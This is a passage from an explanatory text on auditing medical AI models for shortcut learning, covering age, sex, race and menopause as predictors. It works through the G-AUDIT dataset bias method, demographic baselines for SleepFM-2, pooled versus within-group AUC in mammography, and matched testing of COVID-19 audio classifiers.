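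The debate over race in kidney equations offers the clearest case for leaving out a predictive attribute. Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. An equation in wide use from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher creatinine on average at the same measured kidney function. This would raise a Black patient's estimate from 18 to 20.9. In the United States, patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant when their estimate is 20 or below.

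Critics objected that race is a social category and a poor stand-in for whatever raises creatinine, and that the multiplier could delay care. Defenders replied that without it the equation would underestimate Black patients' kidney function, which could lead doctors to withhold drugs or reduce doses. In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a refitted equation that uses age and sex but not race. It still underestimates kidney function slightly in Black patients and overestimates it slightly in others. Adding cystatin C, a blood protein that depends less on muscle, narrows the gap between the groups. The strongest reason to drop an attribute is that the hospital can measure something closer to what the attribute stands in for.

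Once age or sex has passed the questions above, entering it openly as a model input is usually the best default. This keeps the accuracy that Jones and Glocker argue for preserving, and it lets a doctor see what the score already includes.

### Brown and colleagues' definition of a shortcut

Brown and colleagues wanted a definition of shortcut learning that would work for attributes such as age, which partly cause disease. They treat the attribute's effect on a model as the sum of biological effects, which may improve performance, and shortcut learning, which may do harm. They define a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that changes fairness without considerably improving performance. The user decides what "considerably" means and which measure of fairness to apply. For age, Brown and colleagues chose equal error rates, so sensitivity and the false-positive rate should not vary with age.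 Their test changes how strongly a network encodes age and checks whether the error rates also change.

The definition is useful because it doesn't require anyone to classify an attribute as wholly legitimate or wholly spurious. It also covers models that give a true risk factor too much weight at the expense of direct clinical evidence, which Brown and colleagues call stereotyping. They are stricter about attributes such as race that have no known link to disease risk or are social constructs, and think any use of these is likely to be a shortcut.

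A weakness of this definition is that the same use of age can be a shortcut in one population and not in another. In the invented hospital from the previous section, using age as well as the shadow raised the AUC considerably among new patients from the original source, so it would not be a shortcut there. In the clinic it lowered the AUC, so it would be. An auditor therefore has to measure performance in the population where the hospital will use the model. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a model may use a correlation appropriately and still fail because the correlation doesn't hold elsewhere.

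If the clinic instead has the same imbalance as the training data, age improves performance, so its use is not a shortcut. The decision rule can still be unacceptable, because at a threshold of 50% the model misses every younger patient with the disease. Lowering the threshold to 40% would catch the younger patients who have a shadow, whose risk is 43%.

The judgment also depends on the fairness measure. Brown and colleagues fit a curve to each error rate as a function of age and average the absolute slopes. A slope of 0.02 corresponds to a change of about 22% per decade. A model that performs poorly for both the youngest and the oldest patients could have slopes near zero, which would make its use of age seem harmless. The definition also assumes that the label is suitable, so the asthma rule could pass.

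The definition is most useful after the auditor has settled the questions about deployment, purpose and action. The auditor should also define "considerably" as a number in advance, such as how many more patients with the disease the model must detect at the hospital's threshold.

### The Risk of Malignancy Index

Menopause gives these questions a practical test. When a woman has a mass on an ovary, gynaecologists in Britain use the Risk of Malignancy Index, or RMI, to help decide who should treat her. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, recommends referral to a specialist cancer team at a score of 250 or more. NICE's *Appendix* on the index gives the formula:

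RMI = U × M × CA-125

*U* is based on the ultrasound scan, with one point each for cysts with several compartments, solid areas, signs of spread, fluid in the abdomen, and masses on both sides. *U* is 0 for no points, 1 for one point and 3 for two or more. *M* is 1 before menopause and 3 after it. CA-125 is the blood level, in international units per millilitre, of a protein that ovarian cancers often release.

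A woman with an ultrasound score of 3 and a CA-125 of 40 has an RMI of 3 × 1 × 40 = 120 before menopause and 3 × 3 × 40 = 360 after it. The first result is below the usual cut-off of 200 and the second is above 250. NICE's *Tests in secondary care to identify people at high risk* reports no substantial change in accuracy between those two cut-offs.

Multiplying by 3 after menopause has the same effect as lowering the CA-125 threshold for those women. With an ultrasound score of 3, a woman reaches 200 at a CA-125 of about 67 before menopause and about 22 after it. There are good reasons to treat the groups differently. Sundar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic tests for ovarian cancer in premenopausal women with non-specific symptoms (ROCkeTS)*, point out that ovarian cancer is uncommon before menopause, that menstruation can raise CA-125, and that harmless cysts are frequent.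 Unnecessary surgery may also leave a younger woman infertile.

The original 1990 study covered 101 benign masses and 42 cancers. *Biomarkers in Ovarian Pathology* reports that the study found 85% sensitivity and 97% specificity at a cut-off of 200. Later studies report premenopausal and postmenopausal women separately, and their results are worse. *Diagnostic accuracy of ultrasound models for assessment of ovarian tumors* (Lems, Koch and colleagues, 2025) pooled results from 99 studies, some of which gave figures by menopausal status. Sundar and colleagues followed premenopausal women at 23 British hospitals. Both also tested ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model described earlier, which uses age in years instead of menopausal status.

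| Group and source | Test and cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before menopause, Lems and colleagues | RMI, 200 | 53.9% | 93.5% |
| After menopause, Lems and colleagues | RMI, 200 | 77.1% | 85.2% |
| Before menopause, Sundar and colleagues | RMI, 200 | 48.9% | 95.4% |
| Before menopause, Sundar and colleagues | RMI, 250 | 42.6% | 96.5% |
| Before menopause, Lems and colleagues | ADNEX, 10% | 88.1% | 83.5% |
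| After menopause, Lems and colleagues | ADNEX, 10% | 94.4% | 61.4% |
| Before menopause, Sundar and colleagues | ADNEX, 10% | 89.1% | 75.1% |

In the British study, 47 premenopausal women had ovarian cancer and a complete score, and the RMI missed 27 of them at the NHS cut-off of 250. These women would still receive care, but at the local hospital, and surgery at a specialist centre improves survival.

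The menopause factor cannot have changed how the RMI ranked these women, because *M* was 1 for all of them. In this group, the RMI had an AUC of 0.85, against 0.89 for ADNEX, and the margins of error overlap. Much of the difference in sensitivity therefore comes from where the cut-off falls. A lower cut-off before menopause would find more cancers but also send more women with benign cysts to cancer centres. The disease also differs between the groups. More than half of the cancers that Sundar and colleagues found were stage 1, and CA-125 detects only about half of early cancers.

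Menopause is therefore a legitimate predictor on most of the questions. The index is meant to estimate risk, and risk really does differ between the groups. A gynaecologist who adjusted a score of 360 again for menopause would count it twice, turning the factor of 3 into 9. The Risk of Malignancy Algorithm, a rival test based on two blood proteins, uses separate thresholds before and after menopause. Doing the same with the RMI would also count menopause twice.

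The RMI does badly when judged by the action it leads to. Lems and colleagues advise against using it, especially before menopause, and Sundar and colleagues recommend ADNEX for premenopausal women. SBU, Sweden's agency for assessing health technology, also found other tests more accurate before menopause, but could not distinguish the RMI's accuracy from theirs after menopause. A predictor can be legitimate even when the weight and cut-off attached to it work poorly for one group.

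### Separating menopause from age

NICE counts a woman as postmenopausal if she has had no period for more than a year, or if she is over 50 and has had a hysterectomy. If a woman's last period was eleven months ago, her score can therefore triple two months later, even if her mass and CA-125 have not changed. After a hysterectomy, periods can no longer show whether the ovaries are still working, so the rule uses age instead. *Evaluation of the Potential Diagnostic Utility* blurs the distinction between age and menopausal status, giving the formula as "U × age × CA125" although it assigns the points by menopausal status.

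Outside midlife, age almost determines menopausal status, so only data from women in midlife can separate the effect of menopause from that of age. In the large American health survey that Pridham, Hayut and colleagues (2025) used in *Systemic physiological cliff at menopause revealed by temporal deconvolution*, 98.3% of women had not reached menopause at 30, and 0.9% had not reached it at 60. The median age at the final period was 50, and half of women had it between 45 and 53. Time since menopause also equals current age minus age at menopause, so a linear model cannot estimate separate effects for all three, however much data it has.

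Pridham and colleagues studied the change at menopause by combining the American survey with records from an insurer that covers about half of Israel's population. The combined data included 300 million laboratory tests from 1.3 million women. Most of these records lacked the date of the final period, and plotting test results against age shows only a gradual change because women reach menopause at different ages. The researchers therefore used the known distribution of those ages to work out the average course of each test before and after the final period, which showed the change more sharply.

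Results jumped at menopause in 52 of 90 tests, by 0.1 to 1.4 standard deviations. The jumps appeared in tests of the liver, kidneys, bones, blood fats and blood cells as well as in sex hormones. Men, analysed in the same way, had no such jumps around 50, which makes ordinary ageing an unlikely explanation. The sizes of the jumps in the two countries correlated at 0.89.

A model given routine blood results could therefore infer menopausal status to some degree without a column for it. The study doesn't measure how well, since it describes group averages and its method does not predict when an individual woman reaches menopause. A rough calculation helps. If results follow bell curves of equal width before and after menopause, a jump of *d* standard deviations separates the two groups with

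AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Ferritin, a measure of stored iron, jumped by 0.6, which gives an AUC of 0.66. Ten independent tests that each jumped by 0.3 would together reach 0.75. Real blood tests overlap in what they measure, so ten of them would achieve less, but a model that also knows the woman's age would do much better across the whole adult range.

Less obvious data, such as skin bacteria, may also reveal menopause. In *Explainable AI reveals changes in skin microbiome composition linked to phenotypic differences*, a model used bacteria from leg skin to classify women as pre- or postmenopausal. Its reported accuracy corresponds to 12 correct classifications among 13 test patients. This is weak evidence, because classifying every patient as postmenopausal would have been correct for 9 of them. The bacteria may also partly reflect age.

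Menopausal status inferred from blood tests is also less reliable than a woman's own answer. Pridham and colleagues found that most tests jumped less at menopause in women taking hormone replacement therapy, whose results looked more like a continuation of their premenopausal ones. A model that infers menopause from blood tests could mistake these women for premenopausal. Ferritin probably rises at menopause because monthly bleeding stops, and a hysterectomy also stops the bleeding, even if the ovaries still work. For a decision like the one the RMI supports, where menopausal status can move a woman's score from 120 to 360, the clinic should ask her and record the answer.

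## Auditing the dataset before a model is trained

After deciding which attributes a model may use, an auditor needs to find out which ones it could exploit. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for this called G-AUDIT (Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced bias Testing). The team is from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2025, and the journal *npj Digital Medicine* had published it by July 2026, according to ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026).

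G-AUDIT scores each attribute on utility, which is how much it reveals about the label, and detectability, which is how well a model can predict it from the input. A model can use an attribute as a shortcut only if the attribute is both informative about the label and detectable from the input. Developers can run the audit before they build a diagnostic model, because neither score requires one. They can also run it on a test set to check whether a model could do well there by relying on a shortcut.

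### Utility

Utility is the mutual information between the attribute *A* and the label *Y*:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no label, where a share *p* of patients have the disease,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

H(Y) equals 1 bit when half the patients have the disease and 0 when all or none do. H(Y | A) is the average uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. The invented X-ray data used earlier, with 1,000 people in two age groups, give a simple example.

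| Age group | With the disease | Without it | Share with the disease | Uncertainty about the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 60 | 400 | 100 | 80% | 0.722 bits |
| Under 60 | 100 | 400 | 20% | 0.722 bits |
| Everyone | 500 | 500 | 50% | 1 bit |

For the older group, the sum is −0.8 × log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 × log₂ 0.2, or 0.258 + 0.464 = 0.722. The younger group has the same sum, so the average is also 0.722. The utility of age is therefore 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. Knowing the age group removes about 28% of the uncertainty about who has the disease.

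Utility falls quickly as the link weakens. If 61% of the older group and 39% of the younger group had the disease, utility would be only 0.035. Ranking patients by age group alone would still give an AUC of 0.61, so a link can have a utility that looks negligible and still be predictive enough for a model to learn.

In a limited sample, any attribute will seem to reveal something about the label by luck, and more so if it has many categories. With 200 patients in 18 age bands, age and an unrelated yes-or-no label would share about 0.06 bits on average. G-AUDIT corrects for this and for the entropies of the two variables. The usual form of the correction is

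adjusted score = (MI − E) / (M − E)

where *E* is the mutual information expected by chance and *M* is a ceiling set by the entropies. A score of 0 means no more than chance, and 1 means that the attribute and the label match exactly. In the invented data *E* is below 0.001 and *M* is 1, so the utility of age stays at 0.278.

### Detectability, and when to hold the label fixed

To measure detectability, Drenkow and colleagues train separate models whose only task is to predict the attribute from the input. They use cross-validation, so that no model makes predictions about data it has trained on:

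1. Divide the dataset into several parts, typically three.
2. Train a model on all the parts but one to predict the attribute, for example age band from skin image.
3. Use that model to predict the attribute in the remaining part.
4. Repeat until every record has a prediction.
5. Calculate the mutual information between the predicted and the true attribute, with the same correction as before.

A model can also score well here without detecting the attribute itself. Suppose the X-rays in the invented data showed the disease clearly but contained no signs of age. A network trained to predict age could still be right 80% of the time by learning to recognize the disease and predicting "over 60" whenever it was present.

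Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) produced this effect on purpose in *Data AUDIT*, an earlier version of the method for images. They created an "invisible artifact" by tagging skin images at random, more often when the lesion was malignant, without changing the images themselves. Where the tag and malignancy were reasonably well linked, networks predicted the tag far better than chance. But among images with the same label, the margin of error for how much the predictions revealed about the tag always included zero.

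G-AUDIT therefore holds the label fixed when the disease produces the input, as a tumour produces the appearance of a lesion. It trains one attribute model on the malignant lesions and another on the benign ones, so neither can predict the attribute by distinguishing malignant from benign lesions. This only partly solves the problem when the label is coarse. "Malignant" covers several cancers, and if these tend to occur at different ages, a network can still infer something about age from the type of cancer.

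Drenkow and colleagues then pool the predictions from these models and calculate one score for the whole dataset, which can let the label affect the score again. In the invented data, a model trained only on sick patients would learn to predict "over 60", and one trained only on healthy patients would learn to predict "under 60". The pooled predictions would again be right 80% of the time. The attribute's utility limits this leak, so the leak matters little when utility is low. An auditor can avoid it entirely by calculating the score within each label group and averaging the results, which is in effect what Pavlak and colleagues did.

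Holding the label fixed is a mistake when the input causes the label. In intensive care, a patient's physiological state affects whether the patient dies. If the attribute also affects death, then death is a collider, and looking only at patients who died can create an association between the attribute and the input even when they are otherwise unrelated. In an example from Drenkow and colleagues, the attribute is trauma wounds and the input is signs of disease. Among patients who died, those without wounds are more likely to have had a disease.

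An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have trauma wounds and 200 have the disease. The two are unrelated, so 40 patients have both. Suppose also that either one is always fatal and that nobody else dies. All 160 patients who died without wounds had the disease, compared with 40 of the 200 who died with wounds. A model trained on the deaths alone could therefore infer the wounds from the signs of disease, and the audit would wrongly report the wounds as detectable. For such tasks, G-AUDIT trains its attribute models on all patients together. When the direction is unclear, it calculates detectability both ways.

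Even when it is right to hold the label fixed while measuring detectability, doing so can hide the most dangerous attributes. Pavlak and colleagues found that detectability fell as utility rose. In the most skewed training sets built by Jabbour and colleagues, all patients with the same label were the same sex, so a score within each label group would be 0 even though sex was a perfect shortcut. For an attribute with very high utility, it is safer to measure detectability on other patients, in whom the attribute and the label are unrelated.

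### Skin images

Drenkow and colleagues first applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images, using malignant or benign as the label. The last column of the table gives the attribute model's F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, averaged over the attribute's categories.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 | 0.952 |
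| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 | 0.918 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 | 0.510 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 | 0.292 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 | 0.288 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 | 0.736 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 | 0.538 |

The year and the image dimensions ranked as the greatest risks. They have nothing to do with cancer, but they can act as proxies for the camera or the clinic. The networks could detect the original height and width even after the researchers had resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels.

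Pavlak and colleagues had found something similar in a smaller collection of 7,387 skin images from two sites. The image's source was the biggest concern, followed by skin colour, the presence of a ruler, and ink marks made with gentian violet, a surgical dye. According to ICT&health, one clinic mainly treated patients at high risk of skin cancer and often placed rulers beside their lesions, while the other was a general practice with a different camera. A model could learn to associate the ruler or the camera with cancer, and then fail on photographs taken with a phone. The ink marks may deserve attention even though they ranked lowest. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* mentions another skin model that gave 40% more false positives when clinicians had marked the skin.

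F1 needs correcting for chance because attributes with fewer categories are easier to guess. A patient's sex had a higher F1 than image width, but guessing between two sexes is right about half the time, and image width has many more categories. The detectability of sex was 0.168, roughly what a model would score if it identified sex correctly 74% of the time. Skin colour was fairly detectable but had no utility, so it offered no shortcut in these data. A model could still perform worse on dark skin, for instance because it was trained on few examples.

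Age had two-thirds the utility of the year of collection, and it ranked as a smaller risk largely because its detectability was so low. But Drenkow and colleagues divided age into 18 five-year bands. A network that perfectly sorted patients into over and under 60 would still score well below 1 on that scale, because it could not identify the exact band. That rough division is enough for a shortcut, and Jones and Glocker's networks made it fairly well from skin images. An auditor worried about age should repeat the calculation with two or three broad bands before concluding that the images contain little information about it.

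### Clinical notes and intensive care records

The second application used 5,201 short passages from medical records at Johns Hopkins. The label was whether a doctor's wording stigmatized the patient, rather than whether the patient had a disease, but the same attributes can act as shortcuts. Each passage contained a keyword and the ten words on either side of it. The keyword "claims", for example, may cast doubt on a patient's account or refer to insurance. The three tasks covered words about the patient's credibility, compliance with treatment, and appearance or demeanour.

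A note's medical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex in the compliance and appearance tasks. A model that relied on specialty could still treat patients differently by race and sex, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. In the credibility task, all three attributes had low utility, but sex had the highest detectability of any attribute across the three tasks.

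It is debatable whether the text produces the label here. An annotator labels the passage after reading it, but the doctor's attitude, which the label is meant to capture, came before the text. Drenkow and colleagues calculated detectability both with and without holding the label fixed, and found fairly small differences between the two results.

The third application used 34,386 patient records from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care stays, with death as the label. The audit covered 40 attributes relating to ethnicity, insurance, treatments and whether certain measurements were missing. These attributes did not include existing illnesses or age, although age was an input to the mortality models. One of the insurance categories was Medicare, which mainly covers Americans aged 65 and over, so an auditor would have to treat it partly as a proxy for age.

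Many of the most detectable attributes were missing measurements. A missing temperature is trivial to detect because the dataset records it as a negative number, but it may also be informative, since staff decide what to measure partly by how ill a patient seems. Ventilator use and drugs that raise blood pressure, such as norepinephrine, were also highly detectable. These treatments indicate severe illness, so a model that forecasts deaths under usual care could reasonably use them. In a model that helps decide who receives these treatments, they could mislead, as asthma did in the pneumonia data.

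Drenkow and colleagues measured detectability with six kinds of model, from decision trees to neural networks, and compared the results with how easily they could recover each attribute from the internal representation of a trained mortality model. The rank correlations ranged from 0.75 to 0.92, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. Detectability is a fairly good guide to what a mortality model will encode, but not to what it will rely on. The scores varied between the six kinds of model, and the more accurate mortality predictors did not always detect attributes better. Drenkow and colleagues suggest using several kinds, which reduces the risk of treating an attribute as undetectable because one weak model failed to detect it.

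### The worst-case calibration

A doctor would find a utility of 0.05 hard to interpret, so G-AUDIT has an optional step that converts utility into a possible loss of AUC. The researchers add an artificial attribute that any model can detect, such as a watermark in a fixed position, an extra word in a text or an extra column in a table. The attribute initially matches the label in every record. They then flip its value in randomly chosen records until its utility falls to the level they want to study, and train a diagnostic model on the altered data.

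The worst-case loss is the difference between this model's AUCs on two test sets. In the first, the watermark appears with the disease as often as it did in training. In the second, every patient without the disease has the watermark and no patient with the disease does.

At the utilities found in the skin images, the loss was about 0.2, and some of the intensive care attributes could also cause a loss of up to 0.2. This is a large loss for such a weak association, since a watermark with a utility of 0.05 agrees with the label only 63% of the time if half the patients have the disease.

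For a patient attribute such as age, the worst case is far more extreme than anything a hospital will see. In the invented X-ray example, the model's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.60 when the link between age and disease disappeared. If the link were completely reversed, every sick patient would be under 60 and every healthy patient over 60. The model gives younger patients a risk of at most 43% and older patients a risk of at least 67%, so it would rank every pair of sick and healthy patients wrongly and its AUC would be 0. An auditor can get a more useful estimate by building the second test set to match the link between age and disease expected at the hospital.

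Drenkow and colleagues call their figure an approximate upper bound because the artificial attribute is fully detectable and real ones often aren't. The bound applies to one attribute at a time. A model that combined age, sex and insurance could lose more than the figure for any one of them.

The evidence that the two scores, utility and detectability, predict harm comes from experiments of the same kind. Pavlak and colleagues added artifacts to skin images in 36 combinations of artifact type and strength of link to the label, then compared each model's AUC on ordinary test sets and on test sets with the link reversed. Their statistical test detected the artifact in 32 combinations. The other four used very light image compression, which had a negligible effect on the AUC. The AUC fell more when the artifact had higher utility. Among artifacts of equal utility, it fell more for those that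 were more detectable, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80. The evidence is less direct for patient attributes such as age, because researchers cannot change them in an image without changing anything else, as they can with an artifact.

### Using the scores

G-AUDIT can assess only recorded attributes. If a set of bone scans lacks menopausal status, age cannot replace it for women in midlife. In the skin collection, image height happened to be available as a clue to the camera. Drenkow and colleagues also excluded images with any missing attribute, which could distort the scores if staff record details more carefully for some patients than others.

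Scores from different datasets are not comparable, so no fixed cut-off separates safe attributes from dangerous ones. The ranking within one dataset suggests which attributes to investigate first. A model may not use a highly ranked attribute, and only tests on the trained model can show whether it does.

The scores also cannot distinguish a useful risk factor from a fault in the data. Drenkow and colleagues leave that judgment to experts. Pavlak and colleagues left age, sex and location on the body out of their ranking of attributes in a skin collection because these are clinically relevant to skin cancer. Leaving them out makes sense when looking for problems with cameras and rulers, but a dataset can exaggerate a genuine risk factor. An auditor should therefore compare the disease rate in each age band of the training data with the rate among the hospital's expected patients. If the odds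 of disease are 16 times as high in older people in the data but only twice as high at the hospital, the data need correcting even though age is a legitimate predictor.

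## Measuring how much accuracy age, sex and comorbidities explain

An auditor who has examined the dataset knows which attributes a model could exploit. Once the model exists, the auditor can also measure how well those attributes predict the disease without the model.

### Baselines and gains

The comparison needs four sets of predictions for the same test patients.

1. A demographics-only baseline uses age, sex and perhaps body mass index.
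2. A comorbidity baseline adds existing illnesses, limited to those that staff had recorded by the time of the prediction.
3. The full model makes its usual predictions.
4. A combined model uses everything in the comorbidity baseline plus the full model's score.

The gain from the comorbidity baseline to the combined model measures how much the X-ray or other input adds to facts the hospital already has. Comparing the full model with a baseline of age and existing illness is less informative, because the model can have a lower AUC than the baseline and still detect disease in patients the baseline misses.

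The baseline also has to be as flexible as the model. If risk climbs steeply after 70 but the baseline can only fit a straight line, a network that infers age from the ribs could beat it just by fitting the effect of age better.

A predictor can be useful even if it raises AUC only slightly. In the invented X-ray data, age alone has an AUC of 0.80, and adding the shadow raises it to only 0.86. But a hospital that used age alone would flag the 500 older people and miss all 100 younger people with the disease. If it also used the shadow, with a threshold of 40%, it would find 60 of those 100 but raise 80 more false alarms. The gain in AUC also depends on case mix. In the clinic where both age groups have the disease equally often, age has an AUC of 0.50, so the shadow could add 0.20.

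A strong baseline built from age, sex and comorbidities doesn't prove that the network takes a shortcut, because the two can have the same AUC while giving high scores to different patients.

The meaning of a gain in accuracy depends on what the baseline includes. In *Beyond Sensor Data*, Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025) compared a model trained on Apple Watch and iPhone data with simple averages of the same measurements combined with age, sex and body mass index. The model did better on 39 of 47 illnesses and medications, with a median gain of 0.017 among those 39. This gain measures the benefit of the learned model over simple averages. Measuring how much the watch data add to age and sex would require a demographics-only baseline. Still, leaving age and sex out of the baseline would have made the comparison unfair, because the model's internal representation predicted sex with an AUC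 of 0.999 and age to within 3.7 years on average.

### SleepFM-2

*Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2* (Thapa, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) provides a demographics-only baseline for an unusually broad set of diseases. The paper reports how well SleepFM-2 can use one night's recordings of brain activity, heart rhythm, muscle movement and breathing to predict who will receive each of 939 diagnoses within six years.

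Patients receive diagnoses at different times, and some leave the study early. The researchers therefore used Harrell's C-index, which extends the AUC to such data:

C = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / comparable pairs

A pair is correctly ordered if the patient diagnosed earlier had the higher predicted risk. Suppose one patient is diagnosed after one year, another after four, and a third leaves the study undiagnosed after two. The patient diagnosed after one year can be compared with each of the others. Those two can't be compared with each other, because we don't know whether the patient who left would have been diagnosed first. The share of comparable pairs that are correctly ordered is on the same scale as AUC.

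| Inputs | Average C-index, Stanford | Average C-index, Harvard |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and body mass index | 0.683 | 0.665 |
| 480 standard sleep measurements, plus age, sex and body mass index | 0.710 | 0.677 |
| SleepFM-2, plus age, sex and body mass index | 0.721 | 0.706 |

Age, sex and body mass index therefore account for most of the full model's improvement over guessing. The sleep recording adds about 0.04 at each hospital, although this is approximate because the top row covers a slightly different set of patients. SleepFM-2's advantage over the standard sleep measurements is larger at Harvard, whose recordings were not used in its initial training.

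The averages hide large differences between conditions. For gastroparesis, in which the stomach empties too slowly, the C-index rose from 0.595 with demographics alone to 0.785 at Stanford and 0.672 at Harvard. For substance addiction, it rose from 0.544 to 0.667 at Stanford and from 0.547 to 0.679 at Harvard. Both conditions are hard to predict from demographics, which leaves more room for a gain. Thapa and colleagues picked out the largest gains among hundreds of conditions, so some are probably inflated by chance. The addiction result is more convincing because it is nearly the same at both hospitals.

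For other conditions, the recording added little or nothing detectable. SleepFM-2 reached a C-index of at least 0.75 at both hospitals for 188 conditions, but only 133 of them passed a stricter test of whether the recording adds to age, sex and body mass index. A high C-index is therefore weak evidence that a model has found a sign of disease. In a separate collection from sleep clinics, the recording alone and demographics alone both had an AUC of 0.68 for identifying people who usually wake unrested. For a past heart attack, the recording had an AUC of 0.77 and demographics 0.74. The recording did far better than demographics on complaints about the night itself, such as difficulty falling asleep, where the AUCs were 0.79 and 0.54.

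The disease comparisons don't include a baseline model that uses comorbidities. The researchers excluded patients who already had the condition being predicted but kept those with other illnesses. A patient with diabetes and kidney disease is more likely to develop heart failure, and the recording may reflect those illnesses or their treatment. After removing the effects of age, sex and body mass index, Thapa and colleagues found that a patient's average predicted risk across all 939 conditions correlated with the number of existing diagnoses at 0.26 and 0.22. These modest correlations suggest that existing illness explains part of the average predicted risk, but a baseline that included the diagnoses would show how much of the model's accuracy they account for.

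### Accuracy within age and sex groups

A more direct way to remove the effect of age is to compare patients of the same age. The auditor divides the test set by age and sex and calculates the AUC in each group. If the age range in a group is narrow enough, the model cannot use age to rank patients, so the remaining accuracy must come from something else.

The AUC for the whole test set can be higher than the AUC in every one of its groups. Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, found this in a breast cancer model trained on American and British mammograms. Its AUC was 0.838 on the American screening exams and 0.892 on the British ones, but 0.945 on the two sets combined. The British collection contained extra cancers, so 31.4% of its exams showed cancer, compared with 0.9% of the American exams. The model could tell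 the countries apart and gave British exams higher scores.

The pooled AUC is an average over all pairs of one patient with the disease and one without, including pairs from different groups:

AUC = Σ p_g q_h AUC_gh

Here *p_g* is the share of patients with the disease who belong to group *g*, *q_h* is the share of patients without it who belong to group *h*, and AUC_gh is the chance that the model ranks a patient with the disease from group *g* above a patient without it from group *h*. The test set had 102 American and 590 British cancers, and 11,491 American and 1,290 British exams without cancer.

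| Exam with cancer | Exam without cancer | Share of pairs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | American | 77% | about 0.98 |
| American | American | 13% | 0.838 |
| British | British | 9% | 0.892 |
| American | British | 1% | about 0.61 |

The two approximate values follow from the pooled AUC and the difference between them, which Tsue and colleagues report as 0.367. In three-quarters of the pairs, the model could get the right answer just by recognizing the country.

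The formula also applies to age groups, because it doesn't depend on what defines the groups. In the invented X-ray data, the model's AUC is 0.70 within each age group, where only the shadow distinguishes patients. In 64% of the pairs, the sick person is older and the healthy one younger, and the model always ranks these correctly. In 4%, the reverse is true, and the model always ranks them wrongly. The other 32% are pairs from the same age group, so the pooled AUC is 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.70, or 0.86. Tsue and colleagues simulated a similar case, with two groups that each had an AUC of 0.7 and had disease rates of 20% and 80%, and obtained a combined AUC of 0.85.

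Pooling the age groups can also lower the AUC. In the clinic where both age groups have the disease equally often, the invented model's pooled AUC is 0.60, even though it is still 0.70 within each group.

Unlike the mixture of American and British exams, which resulted from how the researchers assembled their data, a mixture of old and young patients also occurs in a real clinic. If older patients there really are at higher risk, the pooled AUC correctly describes how well a risk calculator ranks that clinic's patients, but it still exaggerates how well the X-ray distinguishes two people of the same age. Tsue and colleagues discuss a similar case. Diagnostic exams follow up a suspected problem, so they find cancer more often than routine screening does. Their model's AUC on American exams was 0.861 for screening, 0.862 for diagnosis and 0.903 for both together, and they recommend reporting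 such groups separately even though the difference in cancer rates is real.

Relying on the pooled AUC can lead developers to choose the wrong model. When Tsue and colleagues retrained their model with exams sampled equally from the two countries, the AUC rose to 0.861 on American exams and 0.918 on British ones, but the pooled AUC fell from 0.945 to 0.920.

A within-group AUC does not change if the model raises every older patient's score by the same amount, so it can be high even when a single threshold flags all the older patients and none of the younger ones. The auditor should therefore report sensitivity and specificity for each group too. Wide age bands also leave in some of the age effect, since the model can still rank an 85-year-old above a 62-year-old within a band for everyone over 60. Narrow bands may contain too few patients. Even without splitting by age, Tsue and colleagues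 had only 14 American screening cancers from one type of scanner, and the margin of error for that AUC ran from 0.816 to 0.982. One compromise is to compare only pairs of patients of the same sex whose ages differ by at most a year or two, and combine the results into one figure.

### Matched patients, and the sound of COVID-19

Matching means building a test set in which people with and without the disease have the same attributes. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) used it in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* to examine the popular idea that software could detect COVID-19 from the sound of a voice or cough. They counted 93 papers reporting evidence for this by July 2022, 44 of them with an AUC or F1 score above 0.90.

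They collected recordings from 67,842 people in England who had taken a laboratory test for the virus, of whom 23,514 were positive. The best results came from a network that used recordings of people reading out a sentence about cream tea. It had an AUC of 0.846 on a random test split.

Recruitment created much of this accuracy. Some volunteers came from a survey of randomly chosen residents, but others came from the national testing service, which most people used because they had symptoms. Infection and symptoms therefore both influenced who enrolled (infection → enrolment ← symptoms). This made enrolment a collider and strengthened the link between infection and symptoms among the volunteers. In the study, 96% of infected people had symptoms, compared with 27% of uninfected people. Coppock and colleagues assumed 65% and 20% for the general population.

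They calculated how well knowing only whether a person had any symptoms would predict infection under each kind of recruitment. The network did almost exactly as well as this until they matched people on symptoms.

| Test population | AUC of the symptom question | AUC of the network |
|---|---|---|
| As recruited | 0.85 | 0.846 |
| Simulated general population | 0.73 | 0.733 |
| Matched | 0.50 | 0.619 |

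The preprint *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2022) describes how each infected person was matched with an uninfected person of the same gender, ten-year age band and recruitment source. Each pair also had to match on cough, sore throat, asthma, shortness of breath, a runny or blocked nose, and whether they had any symptom at all. This left 907 people with the infection and 907 without. The AUC was similarly low across different kinds of patient in this set. Training as well as testing the network on matched data raised the AUC only to 0.635.

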